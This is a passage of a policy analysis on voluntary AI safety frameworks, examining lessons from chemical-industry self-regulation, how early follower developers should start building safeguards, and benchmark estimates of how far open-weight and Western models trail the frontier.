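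Their explanation is close to the critics' view of thin frameworks. A common code can work as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. It can also protect a member that has an accident, because the member can argue that it followed accepted practice. This works only while outsiders find it hard to see how members perform.

Later research partly confirmed this result. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join the programme. It estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that the same programme made plants safer. In its main estimate, the programme prevented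 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 members' plants, a fall of 69.3%.

The safety result is less certain than that percentage suggests. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 for other plants. The benefit appears only when members' accidents are compared with a statistical estimate of how many the same plants would have had outside the programme. The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and a simpler method that matched similar plants put the benefit at 0.66 accidents. Still, both methods point to fewer accidents.

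Responsible Care could reduce accidents yet fail to cut pollution because companies had different reasons to pursue each aim. In their research presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain that an accident is expensive for the company that has it, and that managers can often prevent one by paying more attention. Cutting pollution requires new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Responsible Care used signed reports and peer pressure to draw executives' attention to safety. This was enough to get companies to prevent accidents, which was already in their financial interest, but not to get them to spend money on reducing pollution for their neighbours' benefit.

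If AI companies behave the same way, a voluntary framework should work best for harms that fall on the company or its customers, such as data breaches and embarrassing output. It should work worst for misuse that harms third parties, and the severe risks that the Seoul pledge covers are largely of this kind. A disaster would also ruin the developer, but the developer's losses would be a small part of the total.

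Research on other voluntary programmes is also divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a debate between economists who find these programmes quite effective at reducing pollution and others who find them useless or worse. King and Lenox discuss the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspected its own members and was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that voluntary programmes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent and able to find out what a company is doing.

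The comparison with AI has limits. The Seoul commitments have only twenty signatories, while Responsible Care had more than a hundred members, so each company should be easier to watch. But results are much harder to measure, because the commitments aim to prevent disasters that may never happen and nobody keeps a public inventory of the dangerous help that AI models give. King and Lenox could expose poor performance in Responsible Care only because American law already required factories to report their emissions.

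### What a weak promise can still do

Defenders of voluntary frameworks can point out that Responsible Care became stricter after critics measured the industry against its public commitment. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's criticism by saying that the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. He also cited the programme's formal recognition at that year's UN summit in Johannesburg, which shows how easily a programme can win international praise while researchers are still questioning its results. By 2005 independent certification was compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal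 government report had credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

Something similar could happen with AI frameworks. An employee who thinks a release is unsafe can quote the company's own policy to a manager, and a journalist can ask why the company missed a date it had set. In court, a published promise can help show what a company knew and what it told its customers. xAI's draft set a deadline for updating it, so anyone could see that the update was late. Even a thin framework usually contains a few such details, but they are useful only where they are specific. A vague policy can also help the company in court by suggesting that it followed normal practice.

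Outsiders can also reward better frameworks. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including how credible the plan is, how likely the company is to follow it and whether third parties examine it. They warned of "safety washing", in which companies overstate the quality of their frameworks, but thought that public grades could start a race to the top because many companies want a reputation for responsibility. A trusted grader stops vague frameworks from earning the same credit as detailed ones. The grades also allow for proportionality, since they depend partly on whether a company's effort matches the stakes.

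Another objection is that a company's motive to look good is weak evidence of whether its framework is adequate. Anthropic also sells to businesses and benefits from a reputation for safety, but that doesn't prove its tests are worthless. A company with harmless models can publish an accurate account of them because its sales department asked for one. Evidence about motives is a reason to check a framework's content closely, but it cannot replace the check.

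### Predictions that differ from proportionality

Some familiar facts fit both explanations. Many frameworks were published around the Paris summit, but sincere companies work to deadlines too. The two explanations differ more clearly on how precise a framework should be. A company whose models are far below a dangerous level can promise to stop at a definite test score and expect the promise not to constrain it for some time. Proportionality therefore predicts frameworks with few present duties and clear triggers for further ones, much like the rules for a small chemical site. If a company mainly wants to signal responsibility without constraining itself, its framework should be vaguest about the trigger, because a clear one might someday delay a product. Vagueness is not conclusive evidence of that motive, however, since a company may also leave out a number because it does not know the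 right one.

The views also differ on what leads a company to revise its framework. On the proportionality view, a company should add tests and safeguards as its models become more capable, even without outside pressure. If frameworks are mainly signals, companies should instead revise them in response to a new summit, a published grade, a large customer's requirements or a change in the law. A company might then release several much stronger models without changing its framework, but rewrite it within months of a new legal duty.

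Private testing may be the clearest difference between a company that sincerely believes its models are harmless and one that published a framework only for appearances. The sincere company has a reason to run some inexpensive tests anyway, because it would want to know if its models stopped being harmless. It should have results on file for each major model, even if its framework is only a few pages long. The other company has no reason to run tests that nobody will see. An auditor could ask both companies for their results and the dates of the tests.

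## The case for preparing early

A company can be right that its current model is harmless and still be unprepared for the next one. People who want followers to prepare early therefore care less about why a company wrote a thin framework than about when it starts preparing. If it starts too late, it ends up with a dangerous model and no safeguards, whether it was honest or cynical. On this view, a follower's duties can be light for now, as long as it starts the work that takes a long time early enough to finish.

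### When work has to start

Every safeguard takes time to build and test. To be ready when its models reach a capability threshold, a company must start early enough to finish the slowest safeguard it will need there. If that safeguard takes 12 months, a company 18 months from the threshold has six months to spare, but a company nine months away is already three months late.

Nobody can observe the time left directly, but a company can estimate it from how capable its models are and how fast they improve. If capability doubles at a steady rate:

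starting level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November report for METR, found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If securing a model's weights takes 12 months, at that rate time horizons would double 3.3 times, or grow tenfold, before the work was finished. The work therefore has to begin when models are at about a tenth of the dangerous level. If danger began at a horizon of 270 hours, a company would have to start at 27 hours, about where the best public models are now.

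The result depends heavily on both numbers. In January, METR (2026) had estimated longer doubling times of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 197 days for all its data.

| Lead time | Starting level if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Every 131 days | Every 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% of the dangerous level | 62% | 72% |
| 6 months | 31% | 38% | 53% |
| 12 months | 10% | 14% | 28% |
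| 24 months | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 years | 0.001% | 0.006% | 0.2% |

A company whose models are at 10% of the dangerous level can truthfully say they are far below its thresholds, but it may already need to start work if its slowest safeguard takes a year to put in place. If a safeguard takes five years, no test result would give enough warning, and the company would have to rely on forecasts to decide when to start.

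Testing only finished models delays the warning further. If a company releases a model every six months, its models could pass the starting level just after one test and the company would not find out until the next, so it should add six months to the lead time. A lead time of 12 months then becomes 18, or five doublings, and the starting level falls to about 3%. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) similarly suggested that companies set buffer thresholds deliberately low, so that a model does not overshoot the dangerous level before safeguards are in place.

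### Why a tenth is only a rough figure

Time horizons mostly measure software skill, and a long one does not show that a model could help someone grow a pathogen. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in those two fields and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's November update included some tasks that are harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A company worried about biological weapons should therefore track scores on biology tests and use time horizons only as a rough guide to the pace of AI progress.

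*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size equals about four months of progress, a third of the lead time in the example.

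The pace may also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot easily check the estimate. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a company that needs 12 months to prepare would have to start at a hundredth of the dangerous level.

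All these figures describe the leading models, and a follower may improve faster or slower. It may have too little computing power to keep up, or it may specialise in something like translation that brings it no closer to a threshold. But it can also gain several doublings in one release by copying published methods or building on a stronger model that it downloads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some valuable techniques can also pass to another company in a brief conversation. If a follower stays a steady nine months behind the leaders, it can start preparing nine months later than they should, but the work will take it just as long.

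Even a developer with a large testing department can misjudge how close its models are to a risk threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A follower with a few basic tests will be less sure how close its own models are, so it needs a wider margin.

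### How long safeguards take

The example's 12 months is a realistic time for putting basic weight security in place. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts and sets out five levels of protection. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and rogue employees, while Level 5 is meant to stop the most determined operations of the most capable states. The report also lists urgent steps for frontier developers, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hiring skilled outsiders to attempt a theft. RAND thought a company could take most of them within about a year if it made them a priority. A small follower might move faster because it has fewer copies and fewer staff to control, or slower because it has no security team.

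Defences against the most capable states take much longer to build, perhaps five years by RAND's estimate. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) explain why in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for Level 5. Such defences need special buildings, vetted staff and security features inside the chips, and buyers cannot influence a chip's design once the manufacturer has settled it. They propose doing the slow work first, so that a laboratory could put the full protection in place within six months of deciding to.

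Few followers need Level 5, which Thiergart and colleagues intend mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research. Weight security at any level matters little for followers that publish their weights, because, as RAND notes, there is no point in guarding particular copies of a model once anyone can download it. These companies have their last chance to prevent misuse when they decide whether to release the weights, so they need their test results by then.

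RAND's estimates do not cover misuse filters or evaluation teams. To build a filter, a company has to decide what to block, collect examples, train the filter, measure how many harmless requests it blocks, and pay people to try to get past it. Twenty months passed between Anthropic's first framework and the stronger safeguards it put on Claude Opus 4. Some of that time was spent waiting for a model that needed the safeguards, so the interval does not measure how long they took to build. Still, a leading developer allowed itself well over a year between making the commitment and having to meet it.

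Running an existing test is quick, but building a new one can be slow. Suppose a company wants to compare its model with two specialists on each of 40 tasks, and each task takes a specialist 25 hours. The comparison alone would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year for one person. Microsoft has found that some dangers, such as loss of control, have no accepted test to copy. Evaluation teams also have to keep building harder tasks as models improve. METR said in January that its set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

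A company might write an incident response plan in a week, but staffing it takes longer. RAND's Level 2 already calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times. If someone is always on shift, covering the 168 hours in a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, without allowing for holidays. Level 3 adds experience with state-backed hackers, which few people have. Companies can also underestimate how long even the paperwork will take, as xAI did with its draft framework.

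### The costs of starting early

Early work can target the wrong threat. RAND's experts agreed on basic security but disagreed about what would stop a capable state. Some thought Level 3 was enough, while others thought no system could seriously hinder such an attacker. RAND expected its advice on defences specific to AI to change rapidly. Two years later, its researchers published a separate set of security levels for algorithmic know-how, which, unlike weights, a company cannot confine to a few machines. A follower that had spent its whole security budget on protecting weights would have left that know-how exposed.

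A process that never finds anything can also become a ritual. If a company runs the same virology test on six harmless models, its staff may stop thinking about what the test measures. They may then fail to notice, when testing the seventh, that the questions have become too easy or that the model can now use laboratory software. The unchecked yearly self-assessments in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme carried the same risk. Early preparation can increase this risk because it gives a company more years of reassuring results before it tests a model that could be dangerous.

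Preparing early is also expensive. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that a company that invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. For a small developer, the expense can determine whether it finishes its product at all, and its safeguards are of no use if it goes out of business. The UK government similarly wrote in 2023 that capability scaling, the practice behind most safety frameworks, was not designed for developers behind the frontier.

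A few basic safeguards can be worth preparing early even when a full set is not. Suppose a full set costs a follower 10. If the company waits and its next model turns out to be dangerous, it must hold the model back for a year, losing 40 in sales on top of the 10 for safeguards. If the model is harmless, waiting costs nothing. Preparing the full set now is therefore cheaper only if the chance of a dangerous model is above 20%, since 20% of 50 is 10. But suppose a few basic steps cost 0.5 and would shorten the delay by three months, saving 10. Those steps are worth taking if the chance is above 5%.

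This counts only the company's own losses. A company that would release the dangerous model anyway avoids the 40 and leaves other people to bear the damage, so it has little financial reason to prepare, whatever the probability. Early preparation makes commercial sense only for a company that expects to keep its promise to hold back a dangerous model.

### What to do first

The calculation favours steps that cost little now and would be expensive or slow to add later. The first is to name one person who is responsible for severe risks and can delay a release. Otherwise, a worrying result can sit in an engineer's inbox while the sales team announces a launch date. The second is to commit to running a few existing tests on every major model before release and keeping the scores. Scores from three or four models tested in the same way show how fast the company's own models are improving, which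 it needs to know to apply the lead-time condition. If it begins testing at its fourth model, it will have no earlier scores to compare.

A reporting channel also takes little to set up. The UK government recommended a clear, easy way for outsiders to report flaws, and staff can use the same address to raise warnings. It also suggested telling customers in advance that a company might have to reduce access to a model. Including this warning in a new contract takes one sentence, but adding it to a thousand existing contracts could take months of negotiation. RAND's advice to keep model weights on a few controlled systems is also best followed early, because many other protections depend on it and a small company has fewer copies to track down.

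Much of the remaining work can wait until the basic tests show warning signs. A developer behind the frontier with a mediocre model does not need a large uplift study, a round-the-clock response team or a building that blocks electronic eavesdropping. METR's template for such developers begins with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and leaves the early-warning protocol and the full evaluation process for a later stage. An example framework from METR (2025) for models that may pose systemic risks adds record keeping and preparation for serious incidents, both of which a small company can begin with a shared folder and a list of phone numbers.

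The main danger in this sequence is that the company also puts off the second stage. The basic tests help only if the company has decided beforehand which score will trigger the slower work, and has set that score low enough to leave time for it.

### Buying instead of building

A follower can shorten some lead times by paying someone else, as Cohere did when it used a partner's platform to obtain its FedRAMP authorisation. A developer can also rent secure computing from a cloud provider or license a misuse filter. Nevo proposes that the US government build small, highly secure data centres, which in an emergency could also house a model whose developer discovers only after training that it needs protection. This would suit followers, who are unlikely to build such a facility themselves.

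Good evaluations are harder to buy. An outside team brings expertise that a small company could not afford to employ full-time, and it has less reason to want a reassuring result. But according to the UK government's advice on outside evaluators, the developer still has to give them enough time, a version of the model without its safeguards, and a way to train the model further to see how it could be misused. A company that hires evaluators a week before launch and gives them only the public product will get a weak test.

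Giving outside evaluators access also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up charges. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A developer can reduce this risk by letting evaluators use the model remotely rather than download it.

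Buying help may also work less well in a rush. Followers learn from the same published methods and often build on the same open models, so several could approach a threshold within a few months of each other and all want the same few specialists. A follower that has already agreed terms with an evaluator and tested the arrangement on a harmless model would be better prepared, though it would still need someone inside the company with the authority to act on the results.

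## How far followers trail the frontier

The further a company's models trail the best ones, the stronger its case for lighter duties and a later start on safeguards. Most estimates from 2026 put followers four to ten months behind the leaders. But nearly all of these estimates concern Chinese open-weight models, and the lags of Western companies with light frameworks vary much more. By the same measure, xAI and Meta were about six months behind when they released their August 2026 models. Nvidia and Mistral were more than a year behind.

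### Putting models on one scale

To measure a lag, researchers have to compare models that may never have taken the same test. Most use item response theory, a method borrowed from school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A question that only strong students answer correctly must be hard, so a right answer counts as evidence of greater ability. Researchers can still place two models that took different tests on the same scale if other models took both tests.

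The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, uses a simple version of the method. In the points that CAISI uses to report its results, the rule is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((task difficulty − model ability) ÷ 400))

In May 2026 CAISI estimated the ability of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and 400 extra points of ability multiply its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek's model would therefore succeed about 9% of the time on a task with a difficulty of 1,200, and OpenAI's about 59%.

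Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, works in a similar way but uses scores on whole benchmarks. Epoch AI only scores models that have at least four benchmark results. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The best released models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

### Turning scores into months

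The usual measure of lag is the time between a follower's release and the first release of any model that scored at least as high. For xAI's Grok 4.6, Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 give this result:

1. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, and it scored 156.15.
2. The first model to score at least that much was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, with 156.22, released on 5 February.
3. The two releases were 188 days apart, so Grok 4.6 was 6.2 months behind.

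The data are too uncertain to justify the decimal. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Grok 4.6's score runs from 154.5 to 158.3. The model would have been eight months behind at the bottom of that range and just over five at the top. The leaders' scores are uncertain too, which widens the range of possible lags.

Another method divides the gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains each year. The best released model in mid-August was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was 6.3 points ahead of Grok 4.6. At 14 points a year, that is 5.4 months. Measuring from Epoch AI's trend line instead gives a longer lag of about seven months, because no release since June had kept up with the line. Both of these estimates and the one from the previous method are defensible.

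Tiny differences in score can also change the measured lag by months. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 0.09 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The first model to match Muse Spark was therefore GPT-5.3 Codex in February, which put Muse Spark six months behind on release. If it had scored a tenth of a point less, the lag would have been almost eight months.

Epoch AI also re-estimates every score as new results arrive. In its May data, the first Muse Spark had 155.1 points, which put it two months behind the frontier at its release in April. By September its score had fallen to 152.6, and the same calculation gives a lag of nearly five months. Leaders' scores also change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started at 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*) but had 169 by late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).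 Comparing a follower's old score with a leader's new one can overstate the lag by two or three months.

### The main estimates

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) provides Epoch AI's general estimate, which averages the lag of the most capable open-weight models since January. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas, from mathematics to hacking. Its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for overall and cyber capability.

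Two other estimates cover only cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, and it reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

A forum study measured the lag on each of 17 benchmarks separately rather than combining them into one scale. For each benchmark, it set score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and timed how long after the first closed model an open model reached each level. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed some of them 4.3 months later.

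| Study | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five areas | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
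| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Forum study | 2026 | Open models, nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Forum study | 2026 | Open models, eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI and CAISI disagree less than their figures of four and eight months suggest. In Epoch AI's September data, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly lower than GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months before it, so the gap is close to CAISI's figure. But Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out four days before DeepSeek's model, scored higher, and was five months behind.

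The four-month average also looks like the low end of what Epoch AI's index supports. Edwards and Emberson put the gap at 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, gives Epoch AI's 90% interval as 7 to 11 points, which is roughly six to nine months at that pace.

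The studies do not agree on whether the gap is growing, either. Epoch AI's average estimate of the gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and the forum study also found that the gap had grown since early 2025. AISI found that the gap in cyber capability had shrunk, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It cautioned that open models had not yet had to match the large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made in April.

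### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 may have got no further because it lacks the skill for a particular step, or because it loses track on long tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from few simulations.

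The order of the leaders depends on the subject. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Some followers look almost level with the leaders on particular kinds of work. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested models on 657 office workflows in areas such as finance and sales, Grok 4.6 scored 66.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%.

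None of these studies measured how far followers trail in helping someone make a biological weapon. The closest evidence comes from graduate-level science questions, where CAISI found almost no gap, with GLM-5.2 getting 91.4% right and GPT-5.5 95.5%. But both scores are near the maximum, so the test cannot separate the models well, and answering such questions is not the same as guiding laboratory work. A follower six months behind on a general index could be two months behind in virology, or twelve. Epoch AI also warns that specialised models can get low general scores while being very capable in their own field.

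Training on public tests can make a follower look closer than it is. Developers know the questions in a public benchmark, so a model may learn the answers, or its developer may train it heavily on similar problems. CAISI's results for software engineering fit this explanation:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75% | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | 42% | 44% | 78% |

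The Chinese models trail GPT-5.5 by six or seven points on the public benchmark, but by about 35 on the private one, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. This does not prove that anyone trained on the public test, because PortBench may be harder in a way that favours the leaders. The forum study found the same pattern across many more benchmarks, although several of its "private" ones were not fully private. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively.

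Developers' own results tend to be even more flattering. DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro about level with models released two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests it matched one released eight months earlier. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would have put it at most two months behind.

Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes followers look further behind than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai had written for GLM-5.2, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Researchers who want to keep a test private may also run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

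Studies also count the months of lag differently. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber index, between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Barry counts six to seven months from those releases to mid-October. But GLM-5.3 was out by 17 September, when CAISI published an assessment of it, so its lag at release was at least a month shorter.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, put the lag at five months. They measured from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April to when an open model could build complete exploits on its own, rather than to when one matched Mythos Preview's score. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was still 5 points below Mythos Preview in October. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

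Finally, nearly all these comparisons use released models, while the leading developers have stronger ones that few outsiders can test. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity defenders, and Epoch AI's September data include no general score for it. Counting the leaders' unreleased models would make them look further ahead, but followers have unreleased models too, and a company about to launch a much better one is closer to the frontier than it appears from its released models.

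### The Western followers

Epoch AI's September data can be used to make the same calculation for most of the Western companies in the dispute, but for two of them the calculation has to rely on old models. The table uses each company's highest-scoring model on the general index.

| Company | Model and release date | Score | First model to match it | Lag on release | Lag on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
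| xAI | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 months | 7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 months | 7 months |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 143.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 14 months | 17 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5, April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16 months | 20 months |
| Microsoft | Phi-4, December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | 3 months | No current score |
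| Amazon | Nova Pro, December 2024 | 123.9 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 21 months | No current score |
| Cohere | None | None | None | Unknown | Unknown |

Estimates of how far Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier are a poor guide to how far xAI, Meta, Nvidia and Mistral trail it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored 157.3 and was 4.4 months behind on release. That put it closer to the frontier than the four companies' 2026 models, and Nvidia's and Mistral's models were about three times as far behind as Kimi K3. If trailing the frontier justifies a light framework, Nvidia has a much better case for one than xAI.

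The figures for Microsoft and Amazon don't show how far the two companies trail the frontier now, because they don't cover anything either has released since. Microsoft's figure is also based on Phi-4, a deliberately small model. Amazon's is very uncertain. If Nova Pro's score were at the top of Epoch AI's interval, its lag on release would have been eight months instead of 21.

Cohere has no score, so the index cannot be used to test a claim that its models are too weak to be dangerous, or what Cohere told the White House about developers converging. Naver, Magic, G42, Samsung and IBM are among the other signatories without scores. Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be near the frontier and gives no score to a model with fewer than four benchmark results. A follower can therefore be missing from the index because few people have tested its models, even if it is not far behind.

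The frontier has advanced since September. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models now top Epoch AI's index. A company that has released nothing better since 1 September is three months further behind than the table shows, which would put Nvidia 20 months behind and Mistral nearly two years behind.

Meta, at least, has a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 54 on a coding index, one point below GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The two leading models scored 62. The index tests each model with a coding tool, in Meta's case its own Muse Code, so the score partly reflects the tool's quality.

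### How a new release changes a company's position

A follower's lag grows by a month every month until it releases something better. Then it can shrink by more than a year in a day, as Meta's did in April 2026:

| Date | Meta's best released model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick, on release | 7 months |
| 7 April 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, a year later | 19 months |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark, on release | 5 months |
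| 8 July 2026 | Muse Spark, three months later | 8 months |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, on release | 7 months |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2, on release | 6 months |

On 7 April 2026, Meta's released models put it in the same group as Mistral. The next day, Meta released Muse Spark, which put it close behind the leaders. Muse Spark scored 19.5 points more than Llama 4 Maverick on Epoch AI's index. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, Meta's released models improved by almost four doublings in a single release. A company that planned to start building a safeguard that takes 12 months when its models reached a tenth of the dangerous level would have allowed for only 3.3 doublings.

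Meta's own staff would have had more warning, because they could test Muse Spark while building it. A company should therefore time its preparations by its unreleased models. Outsiders usually can't see those models, so they learn of a jump only after it has happened.

xAI's position has changed just as quickly. It was ten months behind on 16 February 2026 and three months behind the next day, when it released Grok 4.20. Its summer releases did not keep that position, and Grok 4.5 was seven months behind when it came out in July. Google, usually among the leaders, had a similar jump this autumn. Mantell and Stewart gave its Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, a score of 157, and Gemini 4 Argon, released to the public on 13 October, a score of 166. The Flash models are Google's lighter line, so the company's real progress was probably less abrupt.

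Mistral has instead fallen further behind the frontier. Mistral Large 2 was three and a half months behind on its release in July 2024, Mistral Medium 3 was almost eight months behind in May 2025, and Mistral Medium 3.5 was 16 months behind in April 2026. Each model improved on the last, for a total gain of 15 points, but the leaders gained more than twice as much over the same period.

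## Whether models behind the frontier can be dangerous

A company can fall further behind the leaders while its own models improve, as Mistral did. Whether a model is below the dangerous level depends on what it can do, regardless of how it compares with other companies' models. Defenders of light frameworks often treat a company's being behind the leaders as proof that its models are below that level.

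Being behind the frontier is good evidence that a model is safe, but only for a while. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale. If the best model has 80 points and a follower's has 60, the follower can be confident without testing that its model is safe, provided the model really is weaker in the relevant ability. Once the best models reach 150, a follower's model at 110 is dangerous even though it trails by 40 points instead of 20.

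Most companies define their own thresholds in absolute terms, by what a model can do regardless of how good other companies' models are. When the Frontier Model Forum compared six members' thresholds for biological weapons in May 2025, Amazon's was close to those of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models were stronger. At OpenAI's High level, a model gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. At its Critical level, a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

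A model's rank can still affect whether it crosses a company's threshold, depending on the baseline the company compares the model's help with. Anthropic used online resources from 2023 and OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and those baselines stay fixed. Amazon uses other publicly available research and tools, which keep improving. If those tools eventually include a dangerous model that anyone can download, Amazon's model could be just as dangerous and stay below the threshold, because its help would add little. The Forum warned that a moving baseline can hide dangerous growth in absolute ability, although it also thought a fixed one might become too inflexible.

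### When the leaders reached high thresholds

A follower can use the leaders' judgements of their own models to estimate when it will face the same decision:

follower's date = leader's date + lag

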